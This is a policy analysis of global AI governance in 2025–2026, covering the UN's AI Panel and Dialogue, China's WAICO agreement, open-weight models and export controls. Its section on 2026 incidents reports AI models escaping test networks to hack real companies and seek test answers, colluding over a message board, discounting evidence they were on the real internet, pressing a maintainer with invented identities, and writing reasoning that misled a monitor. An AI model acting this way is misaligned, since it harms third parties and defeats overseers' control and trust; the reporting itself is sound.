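- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
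- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children above all, throughout a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The summary is the co-chairs' reading of the meeting, and no government signed it. The third point looks firmer on their list than in the delegations' statements. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes. Those are most of the issues negotiators would need to settle.

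Some of the more concrete discussion took place at side events. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes an expert meeting on a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. It launched a study of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the EU and India, which found common ground on testing models before release, protecting the weights of frontier models and reporting incidents. The co-chairs' four points include none of these measures for secure and controllable AI.

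### Which of the UN's tasks concern security, reliability and control

The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, two of which directly concern these properties. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems covers security and reliability, and "robust human oversight", which the resolution groups with transparency and accountability, covers control. A third subject, making countries' approaches to governance compatible, could help if it led laboratories to test models in comparable ways, but it could equally lead to simpler paperwork for exporters.

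The other four are capacity gaps in developing countries, the social and economic implications of AI, human rights, and open-source software and models. The last concerns access, which is in tension with control, as it was in China's own 2023 initiative. The Assembly listed both without ranking them. An opening clause covering all seven subjects states the Dialogue's purpose as sustainable development and closing digital divides, so safety is on the agenda as something that development needs.

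The Panel's scope is more balanced. Its report covers seven domains, and those on the science of AI, security, and management and reliability are all relevant to whether people can rely on AI systems and control them.

Safety and development overlap more than the rankings suggest. Urvashi Aneja, who directs an Indian research studio, told a session in Geneva that "one of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity", according to eTrade for all. Participants said developing countries needed help with evaluations, rules for buying AI, and incident reporting. If a donor trains a health ministry's staff to test foreign diagnostic models before buying them, the ministry gains both capacity and safety, however the UN classifies the training.

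### Nearly every state, or a few

Diplomats often present the choice of forum as a trade-off between how many people the forum represents and how much it can require of its members.

Developing countries argue most forcefully for a universal forum. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of such countries, wrote in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone" and that for the Global South, AI is "first and foremost a development issue". When the Assembly created the two bodies, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance".

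China's foreign ministry calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua. At the vote on the Panel, China's delegate wanted capacity building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work. In Geneva, China's ambassador Jia Guide spoke on the theme of "Bridging AI Divides" (the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University scholar's commentary for Chinese state television, explains this emphasis by saying that for many poorer countries, uses of AI in health or farming are "often more immediate than debates over frontier model governance".

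The EU wants a universal forum for somewhat different reasons. Its representative said in August 2025 that the agreement "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN is still relevant, and stressed the independence of the scientists and the role of civil society. The EU's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called the Dialogue "a unique moment" and gave equal importance to involving stakeholders from outside government.

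Universal membership also has a practical advantage. An attack or a runaway agent can pass through any country's networks, so a procedure for reporting it has gaps wherever a country is missing. The weakness of a universal forum is that every member has to accept the result. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) recognises that universal membership gives the UN its legitimacy but is also its greatest difficulty, since it is hard to get all countries beyond "the lowest common denominator".

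The United States favours smaller groups partly because the Trump administration does not want bodies that Russia and China can influence to write standards for American technology. It prefers "likeminded nations working together", as an official puts it in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A more neutral argument uses the Panel's own figures. If two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power of the largest machines, an agreement between them on testing and securing frontier models would address most of the danger where it originates, and adding 191 other signatories would make little difference.

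But that argument supports a small group that includes China, and the United States has been building groups without China. The largest is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and 35 countries signed a related statement in favour of growth through AI. Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding, and Tanner and colleagues found that several experts wondered what the initiative had to offer without a public plan. The G7's code for developers and the work of the network of testing institutes are also voluntary. Small groups could take on stronger duties than the UN can, but they have mostly not done so on AI safety.

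Governments can take part in more than one of these initiatives. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June and co-chaired the UN Dialogue in July. The EU also belongs to Pax Silica and praises the Dialogue. China promotes the UN while building its own organisation in Shanghai. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that overlapping networks suit a fast-moving technology better than one central body would. The risk is that each group takes up the easy subjects and leaves the difficult ones, such as who must report a stolen model, to the others.

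It would be sensible to divide the work by task. Protecting model weights and sharing the results of dangerous tests are jobs for the few countries that have such models, and the need for secrecy alone would keep that group small. Common definitions, shared evidence and a way to report incidents become more useful as more countries join. Countries without AI companies also have more influence than their share of computing power suggests. Experts at the side event in Geneva pointed out that these countries control markets, energy, components and government purchasing, and could make safeguards a condition of access to all of them. They would need to act together, and the UN is the obvious place to arrange that.

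The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because the resolution directs them to hold consultations at which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities. These will inform the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact that September, when members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted doubted that the Assembly could achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

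## China's own organisation and its offer to developing countries, 2025–2026

China backed the UN's two AI bodies while starting to build an organisation of its own. On 26 July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, the Chinese government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. That day, they also released a plan for what governments should do about AI.

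### The Action Plan of July 2025

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) came out at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its thirteen points are about spreading AI. China wanted more data centres, clean power, shared data and open-source software, and more use of AI in farming, hospitals and government offices.

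Under point ten, which covers safety, governments should assess risks promptly, classify AI systems by category and level of risk, and build a system for testing them. They should also share information about threats, prepare emergency responses, and find ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Under another point, public bodies that use AI in health care, education or transport should check its safety regularly.

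The plan is more practical about emergencies than Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which offered little beyond principles. But the Initiative also demanded that AI stay under human control at all times, which the plan does not repeat. "Controllability" appears only among the plan's general aims and is not defined. The Chinese term, *kekong*, can mean either human control or self-reliance, and a foreign official could not tell from the plan alone which one China was asking for.

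China's most original safety proposal, made in the point on helping developing countries, is for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". With mutual recognition, a health ministry that wants to buy a diagnostic model but cannot test it could accept a certificate from a laboratory abroad, and the developer would not have to repeat the tests in every country. Countries already do this for many ordinary products, and it saves a lot of money.

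It works for those products because the parties agree on the test procedure and can inspect one another's laboratories, but the plan provides for neither. The ministry would also want to know whether the laboratory had tested the model in its nurses' language, since the international testing network found that safeguards work better in some languages than in others. And if the country selling the model issued the certificate, the ministry would be relying on a tester with an interest in the sale.

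The plan has no deadlines or budget and names nobody responsible for any of its points. Nearly every commitment begins with "we need to", where "we" means all parties everywhere. WAICO was the part of China's offer that could become an institution with staff.

### What the WAICO agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyses WAICO's founding agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four aims: develop AI that is human-centric and available to all, widen cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and deal with AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" systems. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, the same limit the UN set for its own AI bodies.

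The fourth aim is worded much like the General Assembly's 2024 phrase, which the United States drafted. The aims that Magliveras lists do not include the word "controllable". China also dropped the word from its UN resolution on capacity building, so Chinese diplomats seem willing to omit their own formula when they want other governments to sign.

Article 3 also provides for WAICO to run a platform that matches supply and demand for AI among its members, help them build capacity, and align their development strategies, rules and technical standards. The organisation would encourage joint research and open-source projects, bring its work into line with the UN's, and cooperate with other international organisations.

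In Magliveras's account, no article obliges members to do anything about safety, such as testing models, protecting their weights or reporting incidents. A member could ignore AI risks and still be in good standing as long as it paid its contribution. WAICO could take up safety later, because its Council may create subsidiary bodies, including a committee on testing if enough members wanted one.

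The Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat supports it. Every member sits on the Council, which elects its chairperson at an annual meeting "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". A decision is valid only if two thirds of the members attend. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

These rules allow a fairly small group to decide. With 29 members, 20 must attend, and 14 votes are enough for the required two thirds. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but 13 of 20 is 65 percent. With 38 members, 26 must attend and 18 can carry a decision, which is fewer than half the membership. But if all 38 attended and voted, 13 opponents could block a proposal. China has one vote, like every other member, and Magliveras mentions no veto.

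Magliveras worries most about WAICO's start. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with three members, and two of them would be enough for a meeting. He thinks one vote could then carry a decision, though this is true only if the other member present abstains and the Council does not count abstentions as votes. Even if both votes were needed, it would be odd for two governments to decide for everybody. They could adopt the financial regulations, and probably the rules of procedure, before most signatories had ratified the agreement. Later members could change these rules only with two thirds of the votes.

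WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The postal scale has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, and WAICO's Council may also consider how rich a member is. The Council may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided it does not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may earn revenue from its projects as well.

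The clause on distortion will probably need interpreting soon. If a Chinese AI company offered to pay for courses that used its own model to teach officials from thirty countries to use AI, the officials would learn something useful and the company would gain thirty potential customers. The Council would have to judge whether the offer was a gift or marketing. The UN has a similar problem, since AI developers may help to fund its scientific Panel, but the UN does not run a platform for matching buyers with sellers.

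Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. A member can leave with a year's notice once it has paid what it owes.

### Who has signed, and whether WAICO exists yet

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Chinese state television reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. By 9 November, 38 countries had signed.

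The table lists 16 of the first 29 signatories and all eight that signed at the end of July. It draws on the ministry's account, Magliveras, Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
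|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

Most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) were in the first group. The United States, the European Union and many of the governments that were in Shanghai that week did not join. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the next day, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

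Magliveras expects the EU never to join WAICO, because it already has its own binding AI law. But that law has not stopped the EU from taking part in the testing network and the UN Dialogue. Human rights are a likelier obstacle, since the EU insisted on them in Geneva and they are not among the WAICO aims that Magliveras lists.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it. The agreement still needed two more ratifications. On 15 November the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, praised China's speed but still described preparations to set up the organisation, so the agreement does not appear to be in force.

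Chinese statements tend to blur the difference between signing the WAICO treaty and ratifying it. Xi announced in July that WAICO had come into being, and Guo spoke of 38 "founding members", but most of the 38 had signed the treaty without yet ratifying it. The distinction may not matter for long, because WAICO needs only three ratifications to start. The UN cybercrime convention already has more than enough to meet that threshold, though it is far short of the number it needs itself.

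### What China claims and what it has delivered

On 17 June 2026, a month before the signing, China's State Council set out the role it claims in a white paper, "More Just and Equitable Global Governance" (China Daily, 2026). At the launch, Wang Yi said that China was speeding up preparations for WAICO and that all parties were welcome. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organisation as a "concrete action" in response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. A separate white paper, which universities led and published on 31 October 2026, is not a government document and does not commit Beijing.

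A more detailed offer followed on 17 July, when China's planning agency and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan covers eight areas, including better data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Whether China has earned the role depends on which kinds of help count. The table groups China's main projects and proposals by what they would give another country.

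| Kind | Project or proposal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Application | MAZU, a system that warns of several kinds of disaster | Chinese developers delivered a version for cities in July 2025 |
| Application | Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable computers can download and run them |
| Application | Better access to data and computing power | Part of the plan of July 2026 |
| Application | A platform to match suppliers of AI with buyers | Waits for WAICO to begin work |
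| Training | Places for visiting scholars from developing countries at Fudan University | A Shanghai programme reported in July 2026 |
| Training | Joint laboratories and courses | Proposed in July 2025 |
| Security | Mutual recognition of safety assessments | Proposed in July 2025 |
| Security | Shared information on threats, and emergency response | Proposed in July 2025 |

China has delivered mostly applications, and the security parts of its offer are still proposals. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes MAZU as a contribution to a worldwide network of early warnings, which may be worth more to a city that floods often than any declaration about AI. China has also provided training, although CGTN's *World AI Conference* (2026), a broadcaster's report of an event where guests praised WAICO, contains little about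 results.

This way of sorting projects is a little unfair to the applications, because a good application has to be reliable. Suppose a city floods on two days a year, and its warning system catches both but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 363 days. The city will get two true warnings and between three and four false ones a year, and after a few years many residents will stay at home when the alarm sounds. A city that receives MAZU gains some reliable AI if it also gets the system's error rates and engineers who know how to measure them locally, but with only the software it has to learn the error rates from experience.

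Training could count as security in the same way, if visiting scholars learned to test foreign chatbots and not only to build their own.

China has done much more to help other countries use AI than to help them secure or control it. Its officials describe its priorities the same way. Guo said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South, and he did not mention safety. China does work on testing models and on loss of control, but this work is mainly domestic, and China has not yet turned it into a service that Kenya or Laos could use.

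China's claim to champion developing countries therefore has fair support if it refers to access, but so far only documents support its claim to lead the world towards secure and controllable AI. Something similar is arguably true of most governments, although members of the testing network, which China has not joined, have run tests together.

### Open-weight models as a "public good"

China's Action Plan calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists define a public good as something, such as street lighting, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. Most AI services do not fit this definition, because the company can close a user's account. Open weights fit it much better, since downloading them leaves no less for others and the developer cannot take back the copy afterwards.

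The computers needed to run the weights are a private good. Llama 3.1 405B, the American model that the testing network used in its pilot, has 405 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 405 gigabytes of memory, which requires six chips with 80 gigabytes each. Engineers can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality, and then three chips are enough. A university in Togo might be able to run that, but a village clinic would need a far smaller model. So the promise of computing power in the July 2026 plan matters as much as the promise of open source.

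The models offer considerable advantages to those who can run them. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines instead of sending them to a company abroad, and it pays no fee for each question. Local engineers can train the model further on a language that its developer neglected. If the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or comes under sanctions, the hospital's copy continues to work. A government worried about digital sovereignty will find this more convincing than a promise of uninterrupted service from Beijing or Washington.

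The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. If testers discover next year that a model gives good instructions for attacking power stations, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want those instructions will keep the old one. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user in an afternoon, and can sometimes see who asked for the instructions.

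The benefit is hard to separate from the danger because both come from the developer's inability to reach the copies. The hospital can rely on its copy for that reason, and so can the attacker. Any mechanism that let the developer switch off the attacker's copy remotely would also let the developer, or its government, switch off the hospital's.

Supporters of open release reply that attackers have other means, including stolen accounts on closed services, and that people who protect networks need good models too. This argument is strong for models whose abilities are already common, but much weaker for the first open model that can do something new and dangerous, because defenders then have to repair their systems after attackers have the tool. A developer could reduce the problem by offering a new model only through its own servers at first and releasing the weights after several months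 of testing and repairs. Poorer users would still get the model, but later.

Chinese policy allows for this. The Action Plan proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities and an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. This implies that some resources are too sensitive to share, but the plan does not explain how to identify them. China's standards committee worries about copies that developers cannot repair, so the objection comes from China as well as the United States.

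### Washington's complaint and Beijing's export controls

American companies have also adopted the open-weight models that China offers as a public good. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that startups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

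The risk depends on how a company uses the model. A company that sends questions to a service in China hands over whatever data they contain, but it can keep that data on its own servers if it runs the weights there. Any behaviour that someone planted during training would still be present in the downloaded model. For example, a coding model might write slightly weaker security checks for a particular kind of customer. That possibility is little reason to worry about a model that suggests restaurants, but it justifies caution with power grids and defence contracts, even without proof that any Chinese developer has planted such a behaviour.

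The chairs' point about removal is perhaps their best. Open weights legally free the user from the supplier, but in practice a company builds its products around one model's behaviour, trains its staff on it, and then waits for the same developer's next version. American firms with plenty of engineers would need years to switch, and a ministry with three engineers would presumably find it harder. The chairs' proposed remedy is an American open-weight model, which is as impossible to recall as a Chinese one, so they object more to the models' origin than to their openness.

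On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

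The exemption covers models that people have already downloaded, which China could not have retrieved anyway. A developer whose new model used a listed technology would apparently need a licence, even if a simplified one, before releasing the weights. Officials could then ask for safety tests while refusing a licence could still keep the weights from spreading. They could also refuse licences to keep the best models in China for commercial or military reasons, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell which motive had decided a case.

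The draft also affects developing countries in a way that fits badly with the language of public goods. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign ministry of health could still use a restricted Chinese model as an online service, where the supplier sees the questions and can end the contract. But the ministry might need Beijing's permission to run the model on its own computers, which would make it independent of the supplier.

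China has objected to other countries' export controls for years. It would presumably answer that most of its own technology will remain available and that any state may guard dangerous technology. That position is reasonable, and Washington takes roughly the same one on chips.

### Chinese standards, dependence and the charge of a rival bloc

Critics say that WAICO will spread Chinese standards. Magliveras calls it "a project devised and so far executed by one state, China", and cites a Carnegie Endowment suggestion that Beijing will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. The agreement gives the critics some support, since aligning technical standards is one of WAICO's functions, and the post-Soviet communications body puts it at the top of its own list. The Secretariat will be in Shanghai. No other signatory develops AI on China's scale, so when members need a draft standard, the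 most complete one available will usually be Chinese.

The text does not give China the power to impose a standard. WAICO's other members can outvote it, and "align and coordinate" does not amount to an order. In the Action Plan, China also supports the established international standards bodies, where Western companies have plenty of influence. Magliveras thinks WAICO might go further and adopt binding principles, which the UN's scientific Panel would have to build on if asked to draft a law. But the General Assembly told the Panel to be non-prescriptive, so it cannot draft one for now. Even without binding principles, if thirty governments write the same Chinese-drafted test into their purchasing rules, companies that want to sell to them will follow it.

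Some governments also fear that such standards would treat political speech as a hazard, as China's standards do. The aims and functions that Magliveras describes neither require this nor rule it out, since they do not mention freedom of expression. Some signatories might welcome such a standard, but the governments of Brazil and Kenya, where politics is more openly contested than in Belarus or Laos, would have to explain it to their courts and newspapers.

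The charge of dependence is harder to dismiss, because a platform that matches supply and demand among the members will have many buyers and, for advanced AI, essentially one large seller. Article 3 describes something close to trade promotion, even if the buyers welcome it. China's own doctrine gives them reason to be careful. Xi wants "autonomously controllable" chips and software for China, and Tajikistan's government could apply the same reasoning to what it buys from China.

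Most of these countries cannot avoid depending on foreign suppliers. They can choose Chinese suppliers, American ones, or a mixture, which is probably safest. A Chinese offer helps them if it gives them a second supplier to bargain with, but hurts them if the contract ties the data centre, the model and the maintenance to one company for twenty years. A buyer can reduce this risk by insisting on open weights, data it can move elsewhere, and training for its own engineers. The agreement requires none of these terms, but members can still ask for them.

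The list of signatories gives mixed support to the claim that China is building a bloc outside the UN. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela all signed, and several of them are deeply hostile to the United States. An analyst at a Russian expert council, cited by Magliveras, connects WAICO with BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. But Serbia, Pakistan, Togo and Georgia, which do not belong to BRICS, also signed. Kenya was a founding member of the testing network that the United States helped to start, and Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration. Governments like these seem to be joining multiple groups, and would gain little from choosing a side.

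On paper, WAICO is open to every state, follows the purposes of the UN Charter and must bring its work closer to the UN's. But it is an independent organisation, and its Council decides who can join. Western governments are badly placed to object to this in principle, because the OECD, the G7 and Pax Silica also work on AI outside the UN, and the G7 and Pax Silica choose their own members. A fairer criticism is that China tells the UN it should be the main channel but puts its own money and ministers into WAICO, which is smaller.

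China's defenders answer that developing countries had no alternative. The Economic Daily writes that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. They are plainly under-represented in the smaller groups. No African or Latin American country belongs to the G7, and Kenya was the only developing African country among the ten founders of the testing network. WAICO gives Togo the same vote as China and asks its poorest members to pay the least.

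This is much less true of the UN, where developing countries already have the votes. The Dialogue in Geneva drew over four times as many countries as have signed up for WAICO. But developing countries lack money at the UN, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has its own budget. If WAICO raises a proper budget and spends it on computers, courses and testers, it will provide what the UN has not, and "useful supplement" will be an accurate description. If it mainly holds meetings, it will add to the fragmentation that the Economic Daily complains about, and a foreign ministry with two people for all of digital policy will have to choose which meetings they attend.

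## AI-enabled attacks and accidents in 2026, and the diplomatic response

In July 2026, the month 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, American AI developers found that their models had broken into other people's computers during tests. That autumn, British, American and Japanese authorities reported a rise in attacks by people using AI. Responding to either kind of incident meant warning the victims, tracing the intrusion and repairing the damage, possibly with help from another country.

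### Tests that reached real computers

Developers measure a model's hacking skills with an exercise called capture the flag, in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and find hidden data. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) recounts how two OpenAI models escaped their closed test network in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an American company, to look for the answers to the test. The breach became the subject of the UN Panel's first brief. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had also used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge.

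Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, but the company did not know who was behind it or which model the agent used. It informed law enforcement. OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

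OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

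Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed three on 18 September (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google's model stopped when it identified the companies as real.

| Who was testing | When the models acted | When people found out | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | The same week, when the victim noticed | Hugging Face told law enforcement before it knew the source |
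| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | July, and August for the January case | The testing firm and the first three victims on 27 July, though one took longer to reach |
| Google | May 2026 | Late July, when the testing firm notified developers | The affected companies, on a date Google has not given |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | The national cyber centre that day, then GitHub and others affected |

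In the last case, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst, an agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

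Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and followed.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of why Claude had attacked real targets. It had thought that Claude took them for part of the exercise, and had put most of the blame on the set-up. In fact, Claude had often had good evidence that it was on the real internet, but had found reasons to discount it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. One kind of monitor would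 have missed the original incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. In August, Anthropic also found the January incident in records that its first search had missed. METR, an independent evaluator, is now investigating all four incidents.

### Who warned whom

The UN's procedure for cyber incidents starts when a victim detects an incident and notifies the country it appears to come from, so it fails when the victim detects nothing. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Only Anthropic, as the developer, could raise the alarm, and it did so about three months after the earliest intrusion.

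Companies gave most of the warnings, and some of these worked well. OpenAI's openness prompted Anthropic to begin its search. The testing firm Irregular, whose set-up was partly at fault in the Anthropic and Google cases, says it notified all the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic gave the software registry the traces of its malicious package, and AISI helped GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, remove what the agents had left behind.

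Governments were less visibly involved. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the day it found the problem, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic and Google said they had contacted the victims but did not mention contacting their governments. Neither company named the victims or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether these models entered a foreign company's systems.

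In the United States, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents. Such a law could require developers to notify the US government, but officials would still have to decide whether to tell other governments, such as Indonesia's or China's. The OECD runs an international incident monitor, but it is no substitute for a warning. Its entry on Meta, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's views.

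The most useful foreign help Hugging Face received was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it downloaded and ran on its own computers. It wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Sherman argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself. He is right about this case, but Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run privately and without a provider's filters, and an equally good American open-weight model would have served. American providers could also give approved investigators versions of their models with fewer restrictions.

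### More attacks by people using AI

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC had expected capable open-source models to make attack tools easier to build. The agency saw nothing novel in the autumn attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

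On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It named no culprits and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). That week CISA, the American cyber agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, a description too vague to compare with other reports.

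Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 reports a day, more than seven times the spring rate.

AI probably played a part in many of the 830 breaches, but not all of them. The figure counts reports rather than attacks, so a break-in at one firm that stores data for 50 others may produce 50 reports. It also covers only 16 days. The increase is too large to dismiss, but these numbers don't show how much of it is due to AI.

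The information that defenders need is fairly easy to share. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI listed 102 IP addresses and traces that defenders can use to recognise ARTEX. A bank in Shanghai can block the addresses as easily as a bank in Chicago, and no negotiation was needed. But attackers can also read the list and move to other machines. A private warning would stay useful for longer but protect fewer people.

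Tracing the attackers takes more cooperation, because an attack may pass through machines in several countries and investigators need the records from each before they are deleted. The two cybercrime treaties allow countries to request these records from each other, but neither treaty yet binds China or Russia.

Patching computers requires the least diplomacy of any response. If the NCSC is right that good practice stops nearly all these attacks, a country that patches its own computers also protects its neighbours, because attackers often use one victim's computers to reach the next. A government with few security engineers may benefit more from training and funding for this work than from another agreement.

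### Whom to warn about weak encryption

In November 2026, AI research began to raise doubts about several of the encryption methods that protect bank transfers, state secrets and software updates, any of which would take more than a week to fix if broken.

Some of the research is public. Early in the month Google DeepMind announced that its agents had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of a widely used encryption method, according to Digg (2026, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*). On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack. An outside panel of cryptographers judged that the attack does not break the American standards, but expected it to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026, *Initial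 Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*). NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

Other discoveries are still secret. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that they concern encryption in current use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, 2026). They led American officials, who saw no "immediate and widespread threat", to urge a faster move to newer methods.

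Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can tell the manufacturer privately, wait for the repair and then publish. An encryption method has no single manufacturer. Millions of organisations use it, and each must replace it separately. Delay is also costly, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists. Cryptographers often use a rule named after the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to a new method takes *y* years, and the old method will fall in *z* years, the owner has a problem when

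*x* + *y* > *z*

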